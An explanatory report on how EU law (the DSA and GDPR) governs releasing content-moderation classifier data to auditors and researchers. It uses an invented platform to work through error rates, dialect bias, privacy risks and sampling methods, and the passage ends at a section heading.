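# Releasing content-moderation data to outside researchers: audit duties and user privacy

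## What platforms release, to whom, and whose privacy is at stake

In content moderation, an online service decides whether to leave up, hide, remove or report what people write and post. Large services receive too much content for people to read, so software reviews it first. A classifier is a model that assigns content to a category, such as hate speech or self-harm. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, social networks now use classifiers to sort content into what stays up, what comes down and what goes to a human reviewer.

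Errors in this sorting silence some people and leave others unprotected, and platforms hold most of the data outsiders would need to count those errors. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to disclose part of that data to the public, auditors and researchers. "Platform" here means any service that carries users' content or conversations, including chatbots. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the law's strictest tier as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that audit, data-access and reporting duties now apply to ChatGPT's search function. That function has 159.1 million users, who are only some of the people who use the chatbot.

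Content-moderation data comes from things people wrote, often without expecting a stranger to read them. Outside researchers need this data to detect faulty classifiers, but it can also reveal who wrote about wanting to die.

### From a message to a decision

Pigeon, an invented social network, has 50 million monthly users in the EU. A classifier checks each group message for signs of self-harm and gives it a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores indicating greater confidence that the signs are present. If the score is above Pigeon's chosen threshold of 0.8, Pigeon removes the message from the group and shows its author a helpline number.

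Commercial classifiers work in much the same way. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its moderation models take in text and return a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category, plus one overall flag. Three categories concern self-harm: content that promotes or depicts it, statements by someone who intends to do it, and instructions for it. The developer decides what happens when text is flagged. OpenAI warns that it keeps upgrading the underlying model, so rules based on particular scores may need adjusting. An auditor who compares scores from different months needs to know which version of the model produced them.

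Whether a flag counts as an error depends on the action that follows it. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, runs a self-harm classifier on live conversations, and a flag brings up a banner with helplines. The classifier is designed to flag fiction about suicide too, so it is working correctly when a short story brings up the banner, but most people would call it a mistake if Pigeon hid the same story.

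Suppose that careful human readers could judge a million of Pigeon's messages and compare their verdicts with the classifier's:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses self-harm | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Acceptable | 600 | 998,900 | 999,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 600 acceptable messages that the classifier flagged are false positives. Recall is the share of unacceptable messages that the classifier flags, here 400 out of 500, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 400 out of 1,000, or 40%.

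Precision is this low because self-harm is rare, even though the classifier wrongly flags only 0.06% of acceptable messages. The 500 in the table is based on an estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

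Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is also nearly useless when violations are rare. Pigeon's classifier is 99.93% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would reach 99.95%. Real reports have the same problem. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the figures that eight large social networks reported for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52, while YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 and a recall of 0.0015 for user content.

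If Pigeon raised its threshold to 0.9, it would hide fewer acceptable messages but miss more people in distress. Meta made a similar change in early 2025. It had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved its mistakes in the United States, partly by requiring more confidence before a removal.

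### The question the researchers bring

A group of researchers suspects, with reason, that Pigeon's classifier wrongly flags speakers of a minority dialect. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) review studies in which classifiers labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. They argue that this happens because classifiers rely more on vocabulary than on what a message does to identify harm. In one test they cite, four models correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences in which people used a slur about their own group with affection or pride.

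Emotion classifiers, which are closer to Pigeon's case, have a similar fault. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) drew on 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area and found that a popular model, SpanEmo, wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in General American English and 60% in African American Vernacular English. Neither work tested a self-harm classifier, so the problem at Pigeon is only a suspicion. It is plausible, though, because a dialect may have an idiom that mentions dying but means laughing hard.

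Suppose the suspicion is right, and 100,000 of the million messages are in the dialect. Of these, 50 express self-harm, and the classifier catches 25. It also wrongly flags 150 acceptable messages. Of the other 900,000 messages, 450 express self-harm, and the classifier catches 375 and wrongly flags 450 acceptable messages. The totals match the table. But an acceptable message in the dialect is three times as likely to be removed (0.15% against 0.05%), and recall is 50% for dialect speakers against 83% for everyone else.

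Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated if an auditor counts only false positives. A classifier that recognizes little of a dialect may flag hardly any of it, and so miss cries for help. They add that making a system less sensitive, to avoid wrongly flagging a dialect's speakers, also reduces those speakers' protection. The researchers therefore have to examine the messages Pigeon left alone as well as those it hid.

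### What Pigeon could hand over

A request for "model outputs" can mean what a classifier returns (labels, scores, and sometimes explanations) or what a chatbot writes back to its user. A chatbot's log may hold both, because a classifier can judge the reply as well as the user's message. OpenAI offers developers scores for each and cautions that even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses something harmful. The difference between replies and scores matters a good deal for privacy because a reply to someone in distress, unlike a numerical score, will often repeat what that person has just confided.

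Pigeon has no chatbot, which leaves five kinds of release, from the least detailed to the most.

Aggregate error rates are percentages calculated over very many items. Platforms publish them in transparency reports, and some add figures of their own. These percentages are the easiest data to release because they describe no individual, but they are hard to check. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision on Facebook at more than 90% for all removals worldwide. Its EU report for the second half of that year put the precision of automated moderation on Facebook at 96%. The two figures differ in scope, and an outsider who has only the percentages cannot tell how much of the gap this explains. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the worldwide figure at around 91% by mid-2026. None of these numbers would help with the dialect question. The EU asks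 very large platforms to break down their error rates by official language, which leaves out minority dialects. Trujillo and colleagues report that Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content.

A statement of reasons is the notice that EU law requires when a platform restricts someone's content, and a copy goes into a public database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, counted 353 million statements from eight social networks in the database's first 100 days. Each record includes details such as the ground for the decision, the type of restriction and whether automation played a part. It leaves out the text and any personal identifier, and offers no direct way to trace the content or the user. These omissions make the records publishable, but they mean that nobody can see which of Pigeon's statements concern dialect speakers, or whether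 the decisions were right. The database also lacks messages that Pigeon wrongly left up, because they produce no statement.

If Pigeon released labels and scores per item, the researchers would get a table with one row for each message, containing a code, the self-harm score, the flag and perhaps the date. They could work out how many messages Pigeon would have flagged at a threshold of 0.7 or 0.9. They could compare dialects only if Pigeon added a column for dialect, and they still wouldn't know which flags were mistakes. A row may also amount to a claim about somebody's mental health, which is untrue if the flag is a false positive.

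An explanation indicates why the classifier returned its result, such as the weight of each word or the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. The researchers might find what they are looking for here if the idiom about dying accounted for most of the score in message after message. Such an explanation also reproduces some of the message's words. More generally, Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022) write in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* that explanations inherently reveal information, and that explaining results for small groups or single people exposes sensitive facts about them. They also note that attackers can exploit explanations to learn about a model's training data.

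The last type of data is the text itself, alone or with the conversation around it. A reader needs the text to decide whether a flag was right, and one message is often not enough. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old but innocent when an older sibling is planning a surprise present. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know who sent the message to whom and what came before it.

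### Who receives the data, and whom the data expose

Pigeon would not give all of this to everyone. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes who can access which data. Anyone can read the transparency reports and search the database of statements. The largest platforms must hire independent auditors at least once a year to examine them from within, and they later publish the auditors' reports. The Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator in each member state can obtain data to supervise compliance with the law. Researchers who meet certain conditions can get publicly available data. Researchers vetted by a coordinator can also get internal data for a project, but may have to analyse it in a secure processing environment, a controlled workspace that restricts and logs what they do.

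A platform that releases data to vetted researchers also has to consider the public, because those researchers must commit to making their results public free of charge. A table that Pigeon gives to five people under strict conditions will be used in a paper that anybody can read.

The person most obviously at risk is the author of a flagged message, but the people mentioned in it are at risk too. Someone who writes "my sister has stopped eating again" has disclosed a relative's illness, and the sister may not even use Pigeon.

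The people whose content trained the classifier are a third group, and they do not appear in the released file. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists user-provided information and real-world data from which OpenAI has removed identifying details among the training sources. Companies also test with such material. Anthropic has had newer models continue real conversations about suicide and self-harm that users had shared anonymously through a feedback button. Someone who wrote the words years ago and has since closed the account may still have a stake in what an outsider can extract from the classifier.

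The users whom the classifier never flagged serve as the comparison. They wrote 999,000 of the million messages in the table, including the 100 that the classifier missed. A researcher who drew unflagged messages at random would therefore read about 10,000 to find one of those 100, and the users who wrote the other 9,999 had given Pigeon no reason to look at them.

For the dialect question, the same records combine these exposures. Pigeon does not know who speaks the dialect, so someone has to infer it from the writing. When a dialect is tied to an ethnic minority, this is close to guessing each author's ethnicity. Someone must also decide whether each message really expressed self-harm. The resulting record would contain a person's words, a presumed ethnicity and a judgment on whether that person was suicidal, making it among the most sensitive that Pigeon has. But without such records,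 the researchers cannot show that the 150 false positives exist.

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* had tweets with heavy use of dialect labelled only by African American annotators fluent in it, since outsiders misread the tone. Pigeon's researchers would also want annotators fluent in the dialect they label, but if it belongs to a small community, the annotators best able to judge a message are also the most likely to recognise who wrote it.

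## What the law makes platforms disclose and what it protects

The DSA requires separate disclosures to several audiences, each of which gets a partial view of the classifier. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies whenever these disclosures involve information about people. No EU law requires Pigeon to publish a table that links a person's words to a presumed ethnicity and a verdict on whether that person was suicidal.

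### The duties that reach a classifier

| DSA article | What the platform discloses | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 42 | Accuracy indicators and possible error rate of automated moderation | The public |
| 17 | A statement of reasons for each restriction | The user concerned |
| 24(5) | The same statement without personal data | The public, through a database |
| 37 | Whatever an auditor needs to judge compliance | An independent auditor, whose report later becomes public |
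| 40(3) | Design, logic, functioning and testing of algorithms | The Commission and the coordinator |
| 40(4) | Non-public data for an approved project | Vetted researchers |
| 40(12) | Data already public on the service | Researchers, including those at non-profits |

The percentages come from reports required by Articles 15 and 42. Online intermediaries, except small ones, must report on their moderation once a year. Those that moderate with software must describe it, state exactly what it is for, and give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly EU users and have been designated by the Commission, must report every six months and break down these indicators by official EU language.

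Under Article 17, Pigeon must give a user a statement of reasons when it restricts something. The statement must explain what Pigeon restricted, the facts and the law or house rule it relied on, whether software found the content or took the decision, and how to contest the outcome. It must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible. Only restrictions trigger this duty. If a chatbot responds to a flag by showing a helpline banner, nothing has been restricted, so the provider owes the user no statement and false positives are not publicly recorded.

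Auditors can look much further into the company. For the yearly audit under Article 37, a very large platform must give auditors access to its data and premises. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436 sets the audit method, which includes tests of algorithmic systems. The auditors then give a positive, positive with comments or negative opinion on whether the platform has met its DSA duties. They could conclude that Pigeon had properly assessed the risk of treating dialect speakers unfairly without publishing how often its classifier misjudges them. Pigeon may also cut passages from the public version of the report if they would reveal confidential information about the company or its users, or could harm users. The Commission and the coordinator still receive the full report, with Pigeon's reasons for the cuts.

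Article 40(3) also lets regulators ask Pigeon to explain the classifier itself. The explanation might cover why Pigeon set the threshold at 0.8 and how the classifier performed on test messages in each language. Little of that requires user data, but that provision gives researchers no right to see the explanation.

Researchers who want to read the messages need to request access under Article 40(4). It covers research into systemic risks in the EU and into whether platforms' countermeasures work. Those risks include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, so research into the dialect question qualifies. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets the rules for this access, lists examples of data that researchers may request, including data on moderation systems, changelogs, and archives of moderated content. A changelog would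 show Pigeon's researchers when the model behind the scores changed. An archive of moderated content would hold the 600 false positives from the table in the previous section but not the 100 missed messages, so the researchers would have to request a sample of unflagged messages separately.

To help applicants, Pigeon must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, with the access conditions it suggests for each kind. Applicants may also ask for data that the catalogue leaves out. The European Commission tells platforms to consider whether the catalogue itself could endanger confidentiality or personal data. A column name such as "suspected eating disorder" reveals what Pigeon infers about people, even though it reveals nothing about any one user.

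Under Article 40(12), researchers can get access to data without vetting by a coordinator, but only to data that is already public on the service. On Pigeon, that means messages still visible in open groups. Researchers could search these for cries for help that the classifier missed, but they would find no false positives, because Pigeon has hidden them.

### The Transparency Database

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, a public collection of statements of reasons, is the EU's largest attempt so far to make moderation more transparent without exposing users. In early September 2026, its front page showed 3,804,771,378 statements for the previous six months, or about 21 million a day. They came from 367 active platforms, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated.

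According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a statement disappears from the search page after 180 days and from the downloadable daily files after 540. After that, the public has only aggregated statistics, which cover five years. Anyone who wants to study Pigeon's decisions over several years therefore has to save the daily files before the statements disappear from them.

Without the text and the personal data, what remains of a statement is a form. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists its fields, and an entry for one of Pigeon's hidden messages might contain the following:

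- content type: text
- category: self-harm, with the keyword "suicide"
- date of posting and date of the restriction
- countries where the restriction applies
- automated detection: yes; decision: fully automated
- facts relied on: up to 5,000 characters in Pigeon's own words
- a code that is unique to this statement within Pigeon

The entries have no field for the score, the threshold or the model version, and the language field is optional. Someone who downloaded every entry Pigeon had sent could count its automated self-harm removals by day but could not tell whether a change in threshold had caused a rise.

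Pigeon's messages also reach the database only if they are public in the DSA's sense. Under the law's recitals, a group is public if the service automatically admits anyone who asks to join, but not if a person decides whom to admit. Moderation in closed groups can therefore stay out of the database, although people may confide more there.

### What studies of the database found

Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2024), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, analysed 156 million statements of reasons from two months. TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. X reported using only non-automated methods, while most decisions across the platforms involved automation. The platforms often gave uninformative reasons, and a leading one was that the content fell outside the "scope of platform service".

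Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, whose count of the first 100 days appears in the previous section, compared the entries with the platforms' own transparency reports. A large share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. The platforms only partly followed the database's structure, but the researchers also partly blamed the structure itself, which did not fit everything platforms needed to report.

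The Commission revised the form on 1 July 2025. It replaced "scope of platform service" with "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", and by September 2026 this catch-all was the most reported category. The new label has not made the statements much more informative. A researcher counting self-harm removals cannot tell how many are in the catch-all.

Critics call such statements generic, and platforms can reply that the law forbids them to include personal data. That is a good defence for some of the gaps, namely the missing text and account name, and the ban also gives platforms a reason to keep the facts short. Pigeon, for example, could not paste a message about suicide into the facts field, and even a close paraphrase might let the author's friends recognise it.

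Privacy does not explain every vague or inaccurate disclosure. On a platform with thousands of removals a day, reporting "self-harm" instead of "other violation" exposes nobody, and privacy does not require a platform to misreport whether a decision was automated. Users who receive a notice about their own message already know what they wrote, so if the notice is just as vague, the platform has some reason other than privacy. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had not given a sufficiently specific statement of reasons to Danny Mekić, a user whose account it had restricted.

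Volume is a more likely cause. A platform that files thousands of statements a day will write them from templates, and a classifier that returns only a category and a score provides little detail to include. Platforms may also fear that precise reasons would teach people to evade the rules. They could write better templates despite both problems. Pigeon could write "first-person statement of intent to self-harm, found by a classifier, no human review", which describes the decision far better than "violation of our community standards" and repeats none of the author's words.

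### Could a bystander link an entry to a post?

Suppose a member of an open group on Pigeon sees a message in the morning and finds it gone by the afternoon. The member can search the database by platform, date and type of content, but will find too many matches to tell which entry is for that message. If Pigeon checks 20 million messages a day and flags one in 1,000, as in the table, it files about 20,000 self-harm entries that day, as well as others for spam or nudity.

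On a small platform the same search could succeed. If a forum removed only one text that day, anyone who noticed the post was missing could learn from the single entry that the forum had treated it as self-harm. A small platform therefore has a better privacy argument for reporting a vague category than a large one does. Filling in the optional language field makes identification more likely even on a larger service, which may remove only one post in Maltese on a given day.

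The entry's code could also connect it to the post. The European Commission requires the code to be unique and limits which characters it can contain, but the published rules for the field do not stop a platform from reusing the number in the post's web address. If Pigeon did that, anyone who had saved the address could find the entry, however many others there were. A random code avoids this problem, and Pigeon can keep the list that matches codes to posts.

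The optional field for the source of a complaint, which holds up to 500 characters describing who reported the content, needs the same care. Naming an organisation there does little harm, but naming a private person would expose someone who may have reported a friend out of worry. The European Commission regularly checks the database for personal data, but platforms remain responsible for keeping it out. By the time someone finds a name through a check or a complaint, others may have downloaded the file.

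Pigeon's private list of codes could also help researchers. A vetted researcher could draw a random sample of entries from the public database, ask Pigeon for the messages behind them, and check whether Pigeon's stated reasons match what people wrote. The European Commission points researchers who want the underlying content to Article 40.

### When a coded record is still personal data

A disclosure duty in the DSA does not exempt a platform from the GDPR. Wünschelbaum, in *Without Prejudice to What?*, notes that a later and more specific law would ordinarily prevail over an older one. The DSA prevents this by stating that it applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR, but it does not explain how to apply both laws to the same data. Wünschelbaum proposes taking the DSA's requirements into account when interpreting the GDPR's own open terms, such as "legitimate" interest. In practice, Pigeon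 has to disclose data in a way that satisfies both laws.

The GDPR covers information about an identifiable living person. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Platforms often replace names with codes before they share data, and the GDPR calls the result pseudonymised if someone with extra information could link the codes back to people. The EU's Court of Justice considered how to treat such data in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025.

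The case arose from a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on its decisions. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte, labelled with codes that only the Board could match to people. The Board had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive any comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies use personal data, found that it should have.

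Three parts of the ruling matter to Pigeon. First, the Court held that personal opinions relate to the people who express them, because they reflect those people's thinking. A message to a group will usually meet that test. Second, it held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If the recipient has no reasonable means of identifying the person behind a code, the data may not be personal for the recipient, even though they remain personal for the sender. Third, it held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the sender's position when it collects the data, so the Board had to inform the commenters whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

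If Pigeon gives a university a table of codes, scores and flags, the table is personal data for Pigeon, which can look up each author. It may not be personal data for the university, provided that the researchers cannot match the rows to anything else. That argument is much weaker if the table includes the text of the messages, which can name the author or match a copy elsewhere, or if the researchers pass the table to people who could identify the authors. Pigeon should list researchers as possible recipients in its privacy notice from the start, because an explanation added after a request arrives comes too late for messages it has already collected.

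Anonymising the author of a post does not anonymise the other people mentioned in it. In May 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, commented on a plan to make Google share search data with rival search engines. In comments attached to a letter from its chair (Talus, 2026), the EDPB explained that the anonymisation required there concerns only the user who typed the query. The GDPR still fully applies to other people whose data appear in the query. On Pigeon, the same would apply to the sister who has stopped eating. The EDPB also warned that measures designed for Google's case may not achieve anonymisation elsewhere, so Pigeon could not rely on copying them.

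### Sensitive data and two separate legal bases

The GDPR gives extra protection to certain categories of data, including health and ethnic origin, and forbids their use unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice reads these categories broadly. In *OT* (2022), it held that they include information from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A record that presents someone as suicidal can therefore be health data even if the person never was, so Pigeon cannot assume that false positives are harmless. A column of guesses about dialect may also reveal ethnic origin, even if some of the guesses are wrong.

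One participant in an EDPB consultation objected to so broad a reading, arguing that applying the sensitive-data rules to information that platforms process only incidentally could hinder the removal of harmful content. The objection has some force for moderation, because Pigeon must scan all content to find what is harmful, but less for a release of self-harm records, which are selected because of their sensitive label.

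Anyone who uses personal data also needs one of the legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, and for sensitive data an exception from Article 9 as well. Pigeon and the researchers do different things with the data, so each needs its own. The European Commission sets them out in recitals 15 and 30 of the regulation on researcher access:

| | Pigeon provides the data | Researchers analyse the data |
|---|---|---|
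| Personal data | Legal obligation: 6(1)(c) | Task in the public interest, 6(1)(e), or legitimate interests, 6(1)(f) |
| Sensitive data, in addition | Substantial public interest: 9(2)(g) | Substantial public interest, 9(2)(g), or scientific research, 9(2)(j) |

Pigeon's legal basis is strong but narrow. The obligation covers only processing necessary to provide the data specified in the coordinator's request. If the request lists scores and dates, Pigeon cannot rely on it to add the authors' ages. The obligation also does not cover a voluntary release to a research group outside Article 40(4), for which Pigeon would need another basis and another exception.

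The treatment of sensitive data has a weak point, because the statement that the regulation satisfies Article 9(2)(g) appears in a recital. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding by themselves, so a court could still examine whether the safeguards in a particular release were adequate. Recital 15 also leaves data protection authorities free to assess whether the researchers comply with the GDPR, even after a coordinator's approval.

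The two bases give users different rights. The GDPR's right to object does not cover processing that a legal obligation requires, so an author cannot use it to stop Pigeon from handing over a message. The author can in principle object to the researchers' use of the message, unless the research is necessary for a public-interest task. But researchers who hold only codes may not know whose message they have, and the author may never learn that it was in the sample. Pigeon and the researchers therefore have to provide most of the protection before the transfer.

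Data minimisation is one part of that preparation. The GDPR limits personal data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose, and the access regulation requires applicants to show that their request is necessary and proportionate. In the dialect study, researchers could justify reading some messages from dialect speakers and others, but not every message those people ever sent.

The other is a data protection impact assessment, which describes the planned processing, the risks to people and the measures against them. The GDPR requires one before processing that is likely to create a high risk, and gives large-scale use of sensitive data as an example. The European Commission suggests that researchers use one to show a coordinator that they have considered the risks. Pigeon should assess its own part too. The researchers can judge what might go wrong in their analysis, but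 only Pigeon knows what else it has published that someone could match with the released rows.

### Explaining a decision to the person it concerns

A user whose message was hidden may also want to know how the classifier reached its result. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

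A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh the interests. National law could not impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

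For Pigeon, an author might learn from such an explanation that their message would have scored 0.4 without the phrase about dying. This is useful to the author, who sees only their own words. Researchers would need thousands of these explanations to show a pattern, which would mean reading other people's words, and the judgment gives them no right to do that.

The right to an explanation applies only to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Whether hiding one message is significant enough is debatable, and respondents to the EDPB's consultation raised concerns about applying these rules to automated removals. In its report on that consultation, the EDPB (2026) responds that moderation serves a substantial public interest and that the DSA contains suitable safeguards for users. This response supports the lawfulness of automated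 removal but doesn't settle which removals entitle the author to an explanation.

### What the data protection board left for later

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) cover subjects such as the search for illegal content, complaints, advertising, recommender systems, minors and risk assessment. The consultation on the guidelines drew 33 contributions, more than half of them from companies and business associations. The EDPB announced the final version on 21 September 2026.

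The EDPB document has no chapter on researcher access. One heading mentions Article 40 of the GDPR, which covers codes of conduct, rather than Article 40 of the DSA, which covers researcher access. Respondents pointed out the gap in the draft, and the EDPB answered that it would address the DSA article separately.

The guidelines still help with the stages before a release. They now acknowledge that detecting illegal content often requires personal data, and that a platform may be able to rely on legitimate interests when it searches for such content voluntarily. They also say that an impact assessment is likely to be mandatory once a platform has identified systemic risks. Pigeon can cite the guidelines when it justifies running the classifier.

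Pigeon gets no comparable help with handing the results to a university. The board has yet to explain how the *SRB* ruling applies to vetted researchers who hold scores without a key, how platforms should inform users about a release, or what to do about people mentioned in the messages. Until it does, coordinators can consult the data protection authorities, but authorities in different countries may give different answers. Pigeon's safest course is to treat the released records as personal data throughout. Some of the paperwork may later prove unnecessary, but a platform that wrongly treats records as anonymous may give away health data without safeguards.

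A proposed change in the law could alter the answers. In November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, the Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the change. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

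The Commission's proposal resembles the *SRB* ruling but goes further on one point. Data would not become personal for their holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone, whereas the Court had treated that possibility as a reason to regard people as identifiable when the data are passed on. The proposal would therefore give a university more freedom to share coded records with a partner, but would give less protection to the people who wrote the messages.

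The member states rejected the new definition in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), they kept the current one and added wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable. They also want a definition of scientific research and some exemptions for it. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, after which the institutions will negotiate a final text. A platform preparing a release in the meantime has to work with the existing definition and the Court's reading of it.

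### Do ordinary ChatGPT conversations count?

The European Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a very large search engine brings these duties to a service where people write at length about their health and families. The Commission gave OpenAI four months, until January 2027, to comply with the additional rules. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission, and OpenAI in its transparency reports, have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024.

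The designation brings only some of the duties in the table. Only online platforms send statements of reasons to the Transparency Database, and the DSA classes search engines separately, so ChatGPT, as a search engine, adds nothing to that public record of moderation decisions. Article 40(12) is unlikely to provide the missing data, because it covers what is publicly accessible on the interface and most conversations are private. That leaves audits, regulators and vetted researchers as the main ways to examine how OpenAI's classifiers treat what users write.

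It is disputed whether these duties cover ordinary chats. ChatGPT can answer with or without searching the web, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the designation does not appear to separate search from chat, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate chat separately. They base their case for including chats on Article 34, which requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and its "related systems". The chat function could be such a system. Researchers may request data to study the risks that Article 34 covers, so a broad reading would let them ask how a self-harm classifier performs on conversations without a web search.

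Snapchat offers a precedent for a narrower reading. The Commission designated it for its social networking features and left out its messaging service. OpenAI could argue that a private chat is more like a message than a search. The comparison is imperfect because Snapchat's messages pass between people, whereas ChatGPT's users search and share private matters in the same chat with the product itself.

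It would be difficult to separate ChatGPT's search function from the rest of a conversation. For example, someone might describe weeks of low mood and get a reply that involves no search, then five messages later ask for the nearest clinic, which prompts ChatGPT to search the web. If only search falls within the designation, a researcher might receive the request for a clinic without the messages that explain it. If the whole conversation counts, that one search would give researchers access to everything the person had confided before it. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that Article 34 would allow scrutiny of how the underlying model shapes search results even if the "related systems" argument failed. That would help researchers who study which sources ChatGPT cites much more than those who study whether it recognises when a dialect speaker is in distress.

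## Working out the least data an audit needs

Researchers who apply for Pigeon's data must show that they need it, and they cannot do so with a question as broad as "is the classifier fair?". To work out what to ask for, they must first settle which rule the posts are supposed to break, which posts count and over what period. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show that the law leaves much of this open, since a platform could measure its errors against national law or its own rules, and over all visible posts or only those that users reported.

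| Question | Least data that answers it | Whose posts someone must read |
|---|---|---|
| How many flags are wrong? | Text of a random sample of flagged posts | People the classifier flagged |
| What is the overall error rate? | Text of random samples of flagged and unflagged posts, and the total number of each | Both flagged and unflagged people |
| What share of violations does the classifier catch (recall)? | The same, with many more unflagged posts | Mostly people it never flagged |
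| Do errors fall unequally on different groups? | The same, with a group for each sampled post and the size of each group | Flagged and unflagged people in every group |
| Has the classifier changed over time? | Scores for one fixed set of test posts from each model version | Nobody's, if researchers wrote the test posts |
| Are appeals consistent? | Text, rule and outcome for a sample of appeals, and a fresh decision on each | People who appealed |

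None of these questions requires account names, contact lists or anyone's whole history. Some posts make sense only with the messages around them, so researchers may need a few of those as well.

Answering the question about change over time intrudes the least on users' privacy. If researchers score the same test posts before and after an update, any difference in the scores comes from the classifier. A rise in removals, by contrast, could just mean that people had started posting worse things.

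Published totals show little about how consistently platforms decide appeals. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users had contested internally. This is not an error rate for all decisions, because users choose which ones to contest. It also doesn't show whether two people who posted the same sentence got the same answer. A new reviewer could check this by deciding a sample of appeals again without knowing the first outcome. The reviewer would need the text and the rule, but not the author's name.

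### Estimating what the classifier missed

Suppose Pigeon also has a hate speech classifier, again with a threshold of 0.8, and researchers examine 1,000,000 posts. The classifier flagged 10,000 of them, and 8,000 of those flags were right. Nobody knows how many violations are among the other 990,000 posts, so the researchers read a random sample of 2,000 and find 8. They can now estimate recall:

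1. The violation rate in the sample is 8 / 2,000 = 0.4%.
2. At that rate, the 990,000 unflagged posts contain about 3,960 violations.
3. Recall is 8,000 / (8,000 + 3,960), or about 67%.

A different sample of 2,000 posts might have contained 5 violations, or 12. The exact binomial 95% interval for 8 in 2,000 runs from about 0.17% to 0.79%. Pigeon may therefore have missed between 1,700 and 7,800 posts, which puts its recall, the share of hate speech it catches, anywhere from 51% to 82%. The researchers would be even less certain if they had estimated the 8,000 from a sample instead of reading every flagged post.

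Random sampling spends most of its effort on plainly harmless posts. Missed violations often score just below the threshold, so researchers can divide the unflagged posts into score bands and read a larger share of the higher band. This is a form of stratified sampling. With the same 2,000 readings, it might produce these results:

| Score | Unflagged posts | Posts read | Violations found | Estimated misses |
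|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 20,000 | 400 | 80 | 4,000 |
| Below 0.5 | 970,000 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers multiply each band's violation rate by the band's size, so reading more of one band does not distort the total. Estimated recall is still 67%, but combining the uncertainty from both bands gives an interval of roughly 56% to 71%. A random sample would contain only about 40 posts from the higher band, and would need about 8,000 posts to give an equally narrow interval. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lower band, where the researchers found no violations in 1,600 posts but there could still be up to about 2,200 missed violations.

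### How much reading stratification saves

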